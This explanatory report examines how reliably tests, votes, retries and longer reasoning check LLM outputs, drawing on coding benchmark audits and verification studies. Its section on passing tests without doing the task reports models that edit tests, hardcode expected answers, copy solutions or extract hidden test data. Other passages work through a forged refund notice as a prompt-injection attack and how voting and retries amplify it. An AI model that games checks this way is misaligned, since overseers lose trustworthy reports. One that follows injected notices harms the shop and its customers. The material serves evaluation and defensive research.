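Varying the prompt makes a model's attempts less alike. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, tested five models on 12 benchmarks. In 55 of the 60 model-benchmark combinations, changing the prompt reduced the correlation between which problems different attempts got right. The average reduction was 16%. But less correlation improves the vote only if it makes the right answer the most common one on more problems, and an unusual prompt can also lower accuracy. In Nitarach's tests, using any one of the three alternative instructions for all eight attempts solved 36 to 39 problems, slightly below the ordinary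 prompt's average. Different models can also vote together, though they too share errors.

### Inputs that make a model consistently wrong

Repeated sampling varies the model's random choices but not the input, so the forged notice of a 90-day return period, which could fool both the refund model and its critic, is in every prompt. When it misleads the model every time, all ten answers give 90 days, the semantic entropy is zero and the vote is unanimous. Asking related questions doesn't reveal the forgery either, because the model will consistently allow returns after 60 and 89 days and refuse them after 91.

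Voting stops weak attacks. If the notice works on 20% of samples, a single answer is wrong 20% of the time, but a majority of 11 is wrong only about 1% of the time. If the notice works on 60% of samples, voting helps the attacker, by Condorcet's theorem. The attack then succeeds 75% of the time against 11 votes and 98% against 101. An attacker who can keep rewording the notice therefore needs a version that works more than half the time. Finding one may take longer than fooling the model once, but adding votes then makes the attack more reliable.

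An attacker can also send confusing messages that make the model's answers disagree. The entropy will then rise above the threshold, and the shop will withhold correct replies or send them to its staff. Enough of these messages could overwhelm the staff.

The shop can do better by changing the input between samples, asking for the return period once with the customer's text and once without. If the answer changes from 30 days to 90, the text must have influenced it. Somebody still has to decide which changes are legitimate, because the answer should change if, for example, the customer writes that the coat arrived torn and the policy allows more time for damaged goods. The comparison also doesn't stop an adaptive attacker, who can look for an input that produces acceptable behavior in both runs. Nasr and colleagues' search usually got past MELON, which also compares two runs with different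 inputs.

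## How far can tests vouch for generated code?

A shop can check generated code by running it, so it doesn't have to rely on comparing answers. If a refund program returns $12 for an order that should get $15, the program is wrong, however high the model's confidence was.

A pass is harder to interpret because the tests may be too few or wrong. Recent audits of the best-known tests found many that reject correct code and many that accept wrong code.

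### Kinds of test

A unit test checks a piece of code on one case. Programmers collect unit tests in a suite and rerun it after every change. Benchmarks use hidden tests, which the model can't see while it writes the code, so that it can't tailor the code to them.

A wrong program can easily pass a thin suite. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, describe a task in which ChatGPT had to return the numbers that two lists have in common, in ascending order and without repeats. Its answer amounts to this Python function:

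```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line finds the shared numbers and sorts them correctly. The third turns the sorted list into a set and back into a list, and a Python set doesn't keep its members in order. The function still passed the benchmark's tests. For example, it correctly returns [2, 3] for the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], but if both lists are [6, 8, 1], it returns [8, 1, 6].

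The usual version of Python stores a small set in a table with eight slots, and puts each small whole number in the slot matching its remainder when divided by 8. The number 8 therefore goes in slot 0, ahead of 1 and 6. Numbers from 0 to 7 always come out in order, so a thousand tests using only those numbers would all pass.

In a property-based test, the programmer states a rule that every correct result must obey, and a program checks it on many random inputs. One rule for this function is that the result must be in ascending order. With random lists of ten numbers between 1 and 20, the wrong function would break this rule within a few tries. If the numbers ranged from 1 to a billion, two lists would almost never share a number, so the result would nearly always be empty and the wrong function would pass.

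The rule can also be too weak. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule about order, so the programmer must add that the result contains every shared number, nothing else and no repeats. Together, these rules fully define the right answer, but few real programs have rules this simple and complete. The shop can easily test that a refund never exceeds the price paid, but a function that refunds nothing would pass that test.

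### The effect of more tests

Liu and colleagues built a system called EvalPlus, which gave the first large demonstration that more tests expose wrong code that had passed. They applied it to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks with an average of fewer than ten tests each. EvalPlus works in three steps:

1. ChatGPT reads a correct solution to the task and writes about 30 inputs that might cause trouble.
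2. A program makes about 1,000 more by altering these at random, for instance by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.
3. EvalPlus runs the model's code and the correct solution on every input and rejects the code if their outputs ever differ.

With about 80 times as many tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% (145 tasks) to 76.2% (125 tasks), so about one in seven of its programs that passed the original tests was wrong. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests also moved ahead of it.

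Most of the new tests were redundant. Liu and colleagues found that a selection of 16 per task lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%, nearly as far as the full set did. How they chose the tests mattered. GPT-4 still scored 86.0% on about 11 tests per task that together ran the same branches of the code as the full set, but it scored 78.7% on about 14 that had caught other models' wrong programs. Every test of the function above runs the faulty third line, yet most of them pass. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, can therefore be a misleading measure of a suite, though programmers often use it.

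EvalPlus needs a correct solution to compare with, which a software team doesn't have when it asks a model for a new function. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects even in HumanEval's own solutions, including a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets.

### Tests that reject correct code

HumanEval's tasks are short exercises. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the repair, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then check whether the patch solves the problem without breaking anything else. The project's own programmers wrote most of these tests to check one particular repair.

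In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 were still flawed, but the true share turned out to be higher. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 are all sound.

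The flaws were mainly of two kinds, and both cause false rejections. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

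OpenAI's choice of tasks largely determined what kind of flaw it would find. A test that accepts wrong code makes a task look easy, so most tasks with that flaw would be among the 362 that OpenAI didn't examine.

Models sometimes passed even the unreasonable tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the name from a later version of the software. Such a pass is evidence of memorization, but provides little evidence of whether the model could have solved the problem without it.

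OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Engineers also reviewed the same tasks, with five assigned to each, and judged 249 to be broken.

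This audit found both kinds of error. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers judged the main fault to be that the tests let incomplete solutions pass. The corresponding figure from the agent-assisted review was 4.1%. In most of the other broken tasks, a model could follow the description fully and still fail, because the tests were too strict or the description was incomplete or misleading.

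Leading models had passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the original solution or benefited from tests that were too lenient, but the score doesn't show which.

### Tests that accept wrong code

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how much wrong code passes tests. They collected 11,041 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from the 30 leading coding agents at the end of 2025. They then had GPT-5 write more tests, first for relevant parts of the code that the existing tests didn't run. Next, GPT-5 wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed every existing test, and then new tests to reject them.

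The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Of 100 rejected patches that the researchers examined by hand, 47 had wrong logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others. Patches can also fail by changing more than the repair requires. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) attributes 36.4% of the certainly wrong patches that passed the tests to such changes.

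New tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues checked theirs by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required code to match details of the official solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Without those 53 tasks, the stronger tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15%.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one task, the program had to pass a database password to another program in a new way. The official solution converts the password to text first, and 25 patches that didn't do this failed a new test in which the password was a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong. But the request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so it doesn't settle the question, and an engineer could argue that the test checks for something nobody asked for.

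Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the stronger tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that lenient tests are a bigger problem on SWE-bench Pro than OpenAI's figures of 4.1% or 9.4% imply. A reviewer reading a test suite may easily miss a gap that becomes obvious once somebody writes a wrong patch that passes.

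### Would maintainers accept the code?

Open-source projects have maintainers, who decide which proposed changes, called pull requests or PRs, to merge into the official code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared maintainers' judgment with the automated tests in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

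The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of these patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Functional tests don't measure these faults, but they matter to the people who maintain the code. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems.

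The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. That is a much lower rate than in OpenAI's first audit, but OpenAI had picked the tasks that were hardest for its model, and maintainers judge a patch on more than whether it works.

### Tests written by a model

New code often has no tests, so developers ask the model to write those too. The same error can then appear in both the code and the tests. Suppose a shop allows returns for 30 days after delivery, but the model counts the 30 days from purchase. A customer receives a coat a week after buying it and returns it 33 days after the purchase. The model's function wrongly refuses the refund, but the test passes because it expects a refusal.

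Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured a related effect. They had 11 models write tests for 318 pieces of Java code with known bugs, and ran every test on both the buggy and repaired versions. A test catches the bug if it passes only on the repaired version, and confirms the bug if it passes only on the buggy version, because it then treats the faulty behaviour as correct. Most tests did neither, since buggy code works properly on most inputs. The table gives average shares of all the tests the models wrote.

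| What the model saw | Tests that catch the bug | Tests that confirm the bug |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired code | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| The buggy code | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| The buggy code and a description of its purpose | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Only the description | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Neither, only the surrounding code | 2.5% | 1.6% |

Models that saw the buggy code wrote more tests that confirmed the bug than tests that caught it. Models trained to reason at length were more easily misled, with 4.6% of their tests confirming the bug, compared with 2.9% for the others. The models that wrote the best tests for repaired code also tended to be misled most by buggy code.

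When the model first wrote a description of what the code was meant to do and then wrote the tests from that description alone, the average number of bugs caught by at least one test rose from 45 to 73. Giving the model both the description and the code made little difference. Tests written from the description alone still missed more than three quarters of the bugs.

The bugs came from established software projects, so Zhao and colleagues didn't test how well models catch their own mistakes. The remedy may work less well for those, because a model that has misread the return policy would probably repeat the misreading in its description.

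Other measurements vary widely. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), only about 40–50% of the tests that models wrote were usable. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), model-written tests caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while existing general-purpose tests written by people caught 17.2%. The model had relevant background material, and the comparison may also be unfair to the human tests because bugs recorded in a project's history are often ones its tests had missed.

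A shop that has no tests can therefore gain a lot from model-written ones, but it should supply the expected results itself. Someone who knows the return policy can write down the right decision for 20 difficult cases without knowing how to program.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

A model can sometimes make tests pass without solving the problem, for example by editing the tests or by writing code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens. They changed the tests to contradict the task description and told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions.

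In one version, the researchers changed a single expected result, so that a function that should return 4 had to return 5. GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks from SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter problems. Some of the passes could be good-faith decisions that the test was right and the description wrong. In a second version, the tests required the same function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input, so good faith can't explain a pass. GPT-5 still passed 54% of those tasks from SWE-bench.

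Zhong and colleagues tested several ways to reduce cheating. On the second version of the LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting the model stop and report a faulty task cut the rate from 54% to 9%, though this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Other models, asked to look for cheating in the records of each attempt, caught 86–89% of it on the shorter problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates don't show how often a model cheats when it could solve the task honestly.

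Hiding the tests works only if the model can't access them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

METR (2026) had a similar problem in June when it was trying to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some cases, Sol had extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers.

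The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of runs. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

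### Security faults

Functional tests check that a program does what its users want. Security also requires that the program never do certain things, even when it receives inputs that no ordinary customer would send. Suppose a model writes the web page where the shop's customers look up their orders. The tests log in as a customer, request one of that customer's orders and check that it appears. If the program never checks who owns an order, it still passes every test, but anyone who changes the order number can read other people's orders.

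Yu and colleagues warn that patches that pass weak tests may create vulnerabilities by failing to check their input. More tests of ordinary use wouldn't reveal the fault in the order page. The shop needs a test that logs in as one customer, requests another customer's order and checks that the request is refused. A property-based test can repeat this for thousands of random pairs of customers, but somebody has to think of the rule first.

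Random testing also tends to miss faults with a specific trigger. If a function misbehaves for just one value of a 64-bit number, a billion random tests have about one chance in 18 billion of hitting it. An attacker who can read the code may be able to work out that value. For a range that large, only a formal proof could show beforehand that no such value exists.

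## What happens when a system retries until a check passes?

When generated code fails its tests, the simplest plan is to keep asking the model for new versions until one passes. With perfect tests, this would eventually solve every problem the model has any chance of solving. But real test suites also pass some wrong code, so a system that keeps retrying will sometimes accept a wrong program.

### The retry formula

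Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others. The verifier accepts every right answer and accepts a wrong one with probability f. An attempt then produces an accepted right answer with probability p and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the verifier rejects the answer, and the system starts again with the same chances as before. Whenever it stops, the accepted answer is right with probability

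p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. Allowing more attempts makes the system more likely to return an answer, but that answer is no more likely to be right.

The table shows the chance that an accepted answer is right.

| Chance that one attempt is right (p) | f = 0.25 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 83% | 96% | 99.6% |
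| 0.05 | 17% | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 17% | 50% | 91% |

If a verifier accepts one wrong answer in 20 and each attempt has a probability p = 0.2 of being right, 83% of accepted answers are right. At p = 0.01, the model produces 99 wrong answers for every right one, and about five of the 99 pass. Only 17% of accepted answers are then right, so retrying until the check passes usually yields a wrong answer.

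Accepted answers become more reliable only if the check passes a smaller share of wrong answers (a lower f) or the system gets a larger share of its attempts right (a higher p). Halving f doubles the odds that an accepted answer is right. If p is 0.01, f must be about one in 1,900 for 95% of accepted answers to be right.

False rejections also matter. If the verifier accepts right answers with probability t, the formula becomes pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), so for a given p the result depends on the ratio of f to t. A verifier that rejects half the right answers gives the same result as one that accepts them all but has twice the f.

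### Ways to change f and p

Repeating the check on the same answer can lower f. The Miller–Rabin test does this with each number. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from drawing new answers, which leaves f unchanged. But repetition helps little if the verifier is a language model that accepts the same wrong answer every time.

Better tools can also lower f, for instance by rejecting more wrong answers before a language model judges the rest. *T1* (2025) proves that, in a simple case with two equally likely answers, rejecting more wrong answers always improves the final choice.

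A better model has a higher chance, p, of being right on each attempt, but its mistakes may be harder to catch. The critic that Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested on mathematics accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong solutions and 83% of a much stronger model's. If the critic accepted every right solution, 76% of the accepted answers from a weak model with p = 0.5 would be right. The stronger model would need p = 0.72 to reach the same percentage.

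If p is very low, even a perfect detector of mistakes helps little. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a model that got 952 of 1,319 questions wrong. About 12% of second attempts at these questions succeeded, so finding all 952 mistakes and retrying each once would have gained only about 117 right answers. The best real procedure gained 15, which was not statistically significant.

### Retrying with real tests

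In November 2024, Stroebl and colleagues used generated code to test researchers' hope that weak models could match strong ones by trying more often. They used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier, then checked its decisions against HumanEval+, EvalPlus's fuller test suite. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task. A program that passed the original tests but failed the fuller suite counted as a false acceptance.

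In one task, a program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut off everything after the decimal point, turning 2.5 into 2. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. This would happen even if every model's wrong programs were equally likely to pass the tests, because a weaker model writes a correct program less often. For some models, accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries could have closed the gap. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 tasks that the researchers analysed, more than 10% of accepted programs were wrong.

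The best number of attempts was often below 10 when wrong programs carried a penalty. With a penalty four times the reward, it was at most five for all four models in the main comparison, even if computation was free. With a low penalty, the best number was much higher for some models, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

A limit on attempts helps because problems differ in difficulty. On any one problem, the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as the first. But the system solves most easy problems within a few attempts, so the problems that reach a tenth attempt are mainly hard ones.

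Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. It treats 58% of tasks as easy (p = 0.87) and the rest as hard (p = 0.13). The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows the results.

| Attempt | Tasks that get this far | Share of these that are easy | Chance of accepting a right program | Chance of accepting a wrong program |
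|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 33% | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 18% | 3% | 15% | 21% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.5% | 13% | 22% |

With one attempt per task, the system gets 56% of tasks right and 11% wrong, and leaves 33% unanswered. With unlimited attempts, it answers every task, which adds about 16% of all tasks to the right answers and 17% to the wrong ones. A program accepted on the third attempt or later is more likely to be wrong than right, so the system should stop after two attempts if a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good.

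These models are old, and current ones would solve most HumanEval tasks on the first attempt. The argument still applies to any model that is sometimes wrong and any verifier that sometimes accepts a wrong answer, though with a better model the problem begins with harder tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between accuracy and false acceptances on three coding benchmarks. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked accepted answers and found that more of them were wrong when the model had needed more attempts. Language-model judges underestimated the problem.

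### Choosing a threshold

Many verifiers score each answer, and the shop chooses the threshold an answer must reach to pass. A stricter threshold lowers f but also rejects more right answers. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for each threshold, the share of wrong answers that pass on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers that pass on the vertical axis. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where nothing passes, to the top right, where everything does. A scorer that guesses produces a straight diagonal line.

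Dorner, Chen and colleagues proved in *ROC-n-reroll* (2025) that, for a given question, p and this curve completely determine the accuracy of retrying. They studied rejection sampling, which draws answers until one reaches the threshold. Its accuracy depends on t/f, the slope of a straight line from the bottom left corner to the chosen point on the curve. As the shop makes the threshold stricter, the point moves towards that corner and the accuracy approaches a limit set by the curve's slope there. If that slope is 20 and p = 0.2, the limit is 83%, as with f = 0.05 in the simple formula. The limit is 100% if some right answers score higher than every wrong one.

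A related method, best-of-N, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate for the same average number of answers, provided the curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right. Rejection sampling can stop as soon as a good answer appears. With a perfect scorer and p = 0.5, it needs two answers on average and is always right, while best-of-2 is wrong a quarter of the time. But best-of-N needs a predictable amount of computation, and a computer can generate all N answers at once. As the number of answers grows, the accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit.

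A trial with only a few answers per question reveals little about this limit. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and either of two scorers can rank its answers. Scorer A gives half of the right answers a top score that no wrong answer gets. Scorer B gives half of the wrong answers a bottom score that no right answer gets. Neither scorer distinguishes among the remaining answers. The table shows how often best-of-N returns a right answer with each scorer.

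| Answers drawn | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 28% | 28% |
| 5 | 48% | 33% |
| 10 | 69% | 33% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 33% |

The two scorers perform equally well with one or two answers. With more, A almost always selects a right answer, while B is left with right and wrong answers it can't tell apart. The gain from a second answer depends on the area under the whole ROC curve, which is the same for both, but the accuracy approached as answers are added depends only on the curve's bottom left corner. Dorner and colleagues prove that results up to a given number of answers are usually compatible with either no further improvement or eventual perfection.

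This happened in practice when Qwen3-1.7B answered the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and either Qwen3-4B or the much larger Qwen3-32B scored its answers. Accuracy was the same with both scorers when the system drew few answers, but differed when it drew more.

The limit may also affect training. Developers often use reinforcement learning to reward a model for passing a check and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Dorner and colleagues prove that as this penalty shrinks to zero, the ideally trained model answers as rejection sampling would. Training can therefore reduce the computation needed to produce an accepted answer without making accepted answers more reliable.

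### Selecting the scorer's mistakes

As N grows, best-of-N can get worse as well as stop improving. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but scores higher than any good answer. The chance that best-of-N returns such an answer is 1% for N = 10, 63% for N = 1,000 and over 99% for N = 5,000. Researchers call this decline over-optimisation. Dorner and colleagues show that, when answers are simply right or wrong, it can happen only if the ROC curve isn't concave, as when the very highest scores go to wrong answers unusually often.

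Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with models from the GPT-3 series. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in large numbers, so a large reward model stood in for the true judge, and smaller reward models learned to imitate it. As the researchers selected harder for the small models' scores, the true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in true score followed

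d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from typical ones, and α and β depend on the scorer. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with n, doubling d can take many more answers. If the gain peaks at 25 answers, it disappears at roughly 23,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

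If random errors in the scores are independent of quality and normally distributed, harder selection still raises the true score, though by less than the scores suggest. The decline Gao and colleagues observed therefore needs another explanation, such as a scorer that makes its worst mistakes on unusual answers.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found that accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell in the same way. They also proved an upper bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a good set of answers. One part of the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, because a larger N makes the system more likely to draw a good answer. The other part grows as ε√N, where ε is the scorer's typical error, because a larger N also makes the system more likely to draw an answer that the scorer badly overrates. The best N grows roughly as ε^(−2/3), so cutting the scorer's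 error to one eighth makes the best N about four times as large. The shop usually doesn't know ε for a given question, so it can't tell when to stop.

Huang and colleagues propose a method that limits how much a high score can raise an answer's chance of selection. If the limit is a factor of 20, the worthless answer that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts is selected at most about 2% of the time, however many answers the system draws. They prove that, for any fixed setting of the method, performance won't fall below a certain level as the system draws more answers. That level depends on the scorer's error, and somebody has to choose the setting.

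More training data also improves the scorer, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with newer models, up to 8,192 answers per question and up to 300,000 training comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that holds, doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take about a trillion. For the smallest scorers, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, and under that formula doubling the gain would take about a million.

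### An opponent who chooses the input

The formula treats f as fixed, but f depends on the input, which an attacker can choose. Suppose the shop's refund model decides ordinary cases correctly 90% of the time and its verifier accepts 5% of wrong decisions, so that more than 99% of accepted decisions are right. A customer then pastes in a forged notice that reduces the model's chance of a right decision to 1%, while the verifier still accepts only 5% of wrong decisions. The attack succeeds 5% of the time if the system makes a single attempt, but 83% of the time if it retries until a decision passes, because the shop's software repeats the attack after each rejection.

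If the notice also misleads the verifier into accepting half of the wrong decisions, the attack succeeds about 50% of the time with one attempt and 98% with unlimited retries. An adaptive attacker can keep rewording the notice to push f, the share of wrong decisions the verifier accepts, towards 1, where the verifier no longer helps.

Unlike the Miller–Rabin test, the shop's verifier has no bound on f that holds for every input, but the shop can limit retries. With at most three attempts, the original forged notice succeeds 14% of the time instead of 83%, and staff can decide cases where all three attempts fail. Even one retry may be too many in security-critical uses, where, as Stroebl and colleagues note, the harm from a false acceptance may far outweigh the benefit of a right answer.

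## Does longer reasoning make a model more accurate and harder to attack?

A shop that limits retries can put more computation into a single attempt by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Developers train many current models to write out their reasoning first. Users can often choose how long the model reasons, either with an effort setting such as "low" or "high" or with a budget in tokens, which are words or pieces of words (100 tokens are about 80 English words).

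Longer reasoning usually raises accuracy and often makes a model harder to attack. Both effects have exceptions, and in some of them the extra reasoning does harm.

### What the extra steps are for

A model can't reliably solve some problems in a few words. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) uses logic puzzles in which clues determine each person's position, job and other attributes. The largest puzzles have a grid of 64 cells. At about 100 tokens per deduction, a model needs about 6,400 tokens to fill the grid, even if it makes no mistakes. A model limited to 1,000 tokens has to guess, unless the question concerns only a small part of the grid.

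More steps also mean more chances for error. If each of 64 deductions is right 99% of the time, all of them are right only 53% of the time. If the model finds and repairs half of its errors along the way, this rises to 73%, and if it repairs nine in ten, to 94%. How much long reasoning helps therefore depends on how well the model corrects itself. It has no guarantee like the one for the Miller–Rabin test, because each step builds on earlier ones instead of starting afresh, so an error that the model misses can carry through to the answer.

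Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, directly controlled how long a model reasoned. If the model was about to stop too soon, their software added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When the model reached the limit, the software made it answer. On AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, the model got 57% of the problems right with about 7,300 tokens of reasoning. The methods they tried eventually stopped improving accuracy or reached the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. Even if accuracy kept rising with longer reasoning, it might never reach 100%, because the gains could shrink so fast that it never passes, say, 80%.

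Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) also found in *The Hot Mess of AI* that larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini.

### Hard questions and larger budgets

A model's longest answers are probably its least accurate. Hard questions lead to longer reasoning, so this pattern doesn't show that length reduces accuracy. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 95% right, and uses 10,000 on each hard one and gets 60% right. Its longer answers are less accurate, yet doubling the number of tokens for every question might improve both figures.

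Gema and colleagues dealt with this by comparing answers to the same question. In some experiments they told the model how much to reason, an instruction it followed only roughly. In others they let it choose, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Results from the second method are harder to interpret, because a model may reason for longer when it has already gone wrong, in which case the extra length is a result of the mistake rather than its cause.

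The researchers designed tasks on which long reasoning might reduce accuracy. In one, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% of the time at the longest lengths, whichever way the researchers varied the length. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but setting a larger reasoning budget had no such effect. In their written reasoning, the models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers. When the distraction was program code, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% with larger budgets, while that of OpenAI's o3 improved.

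Models also made mistakes when a question's wording resembled a familiar problem. One question mentions a 50.7% chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models tried to apply the mathematics of the birthday paradox, although the answer is 1. Adding irrelevant statements tended to raise accuracy on this question, most clearly for o3, probably because they disguised the paradox.

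More reasoning can also lead a model to replace a sensible first guess with a worse one. When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits, allowing it to reason for longer made it rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples of other students and their grades largely prevented this.

On the logic puzzles, larger reasoning budgets had mixed effects on accuracy. But when Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1 each answered the same puzzle several times, their longer answers were less accurate. In the shortest answers, the models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they tried one possibility after another and reconsidered conclusions they had already reached.

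Gema and colleagues built these tasks to find failures, so the results don't show how common such failures are. Accuracy stayed high on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, however long the models reasoned.

### Systematic and random errors

The length of the reasoning can also affect what kind of mistakes a model makes. Hägele and colleagues generally asked each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

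error = bias² + variance

The bias is the systematic part of the error, measured by how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and the variance is the random part, measured by how much its answers scatter around that average.

Suppose two models each answer a four-option question correctly 40% of the time. Model A spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, while model B always picks the same wrong one. Using squared error, one of several measures the researchers tried, 60% of A's error is random, compared with 40% of B's. A majority vote over many samples would give the right answer for A but the wrong one for B.

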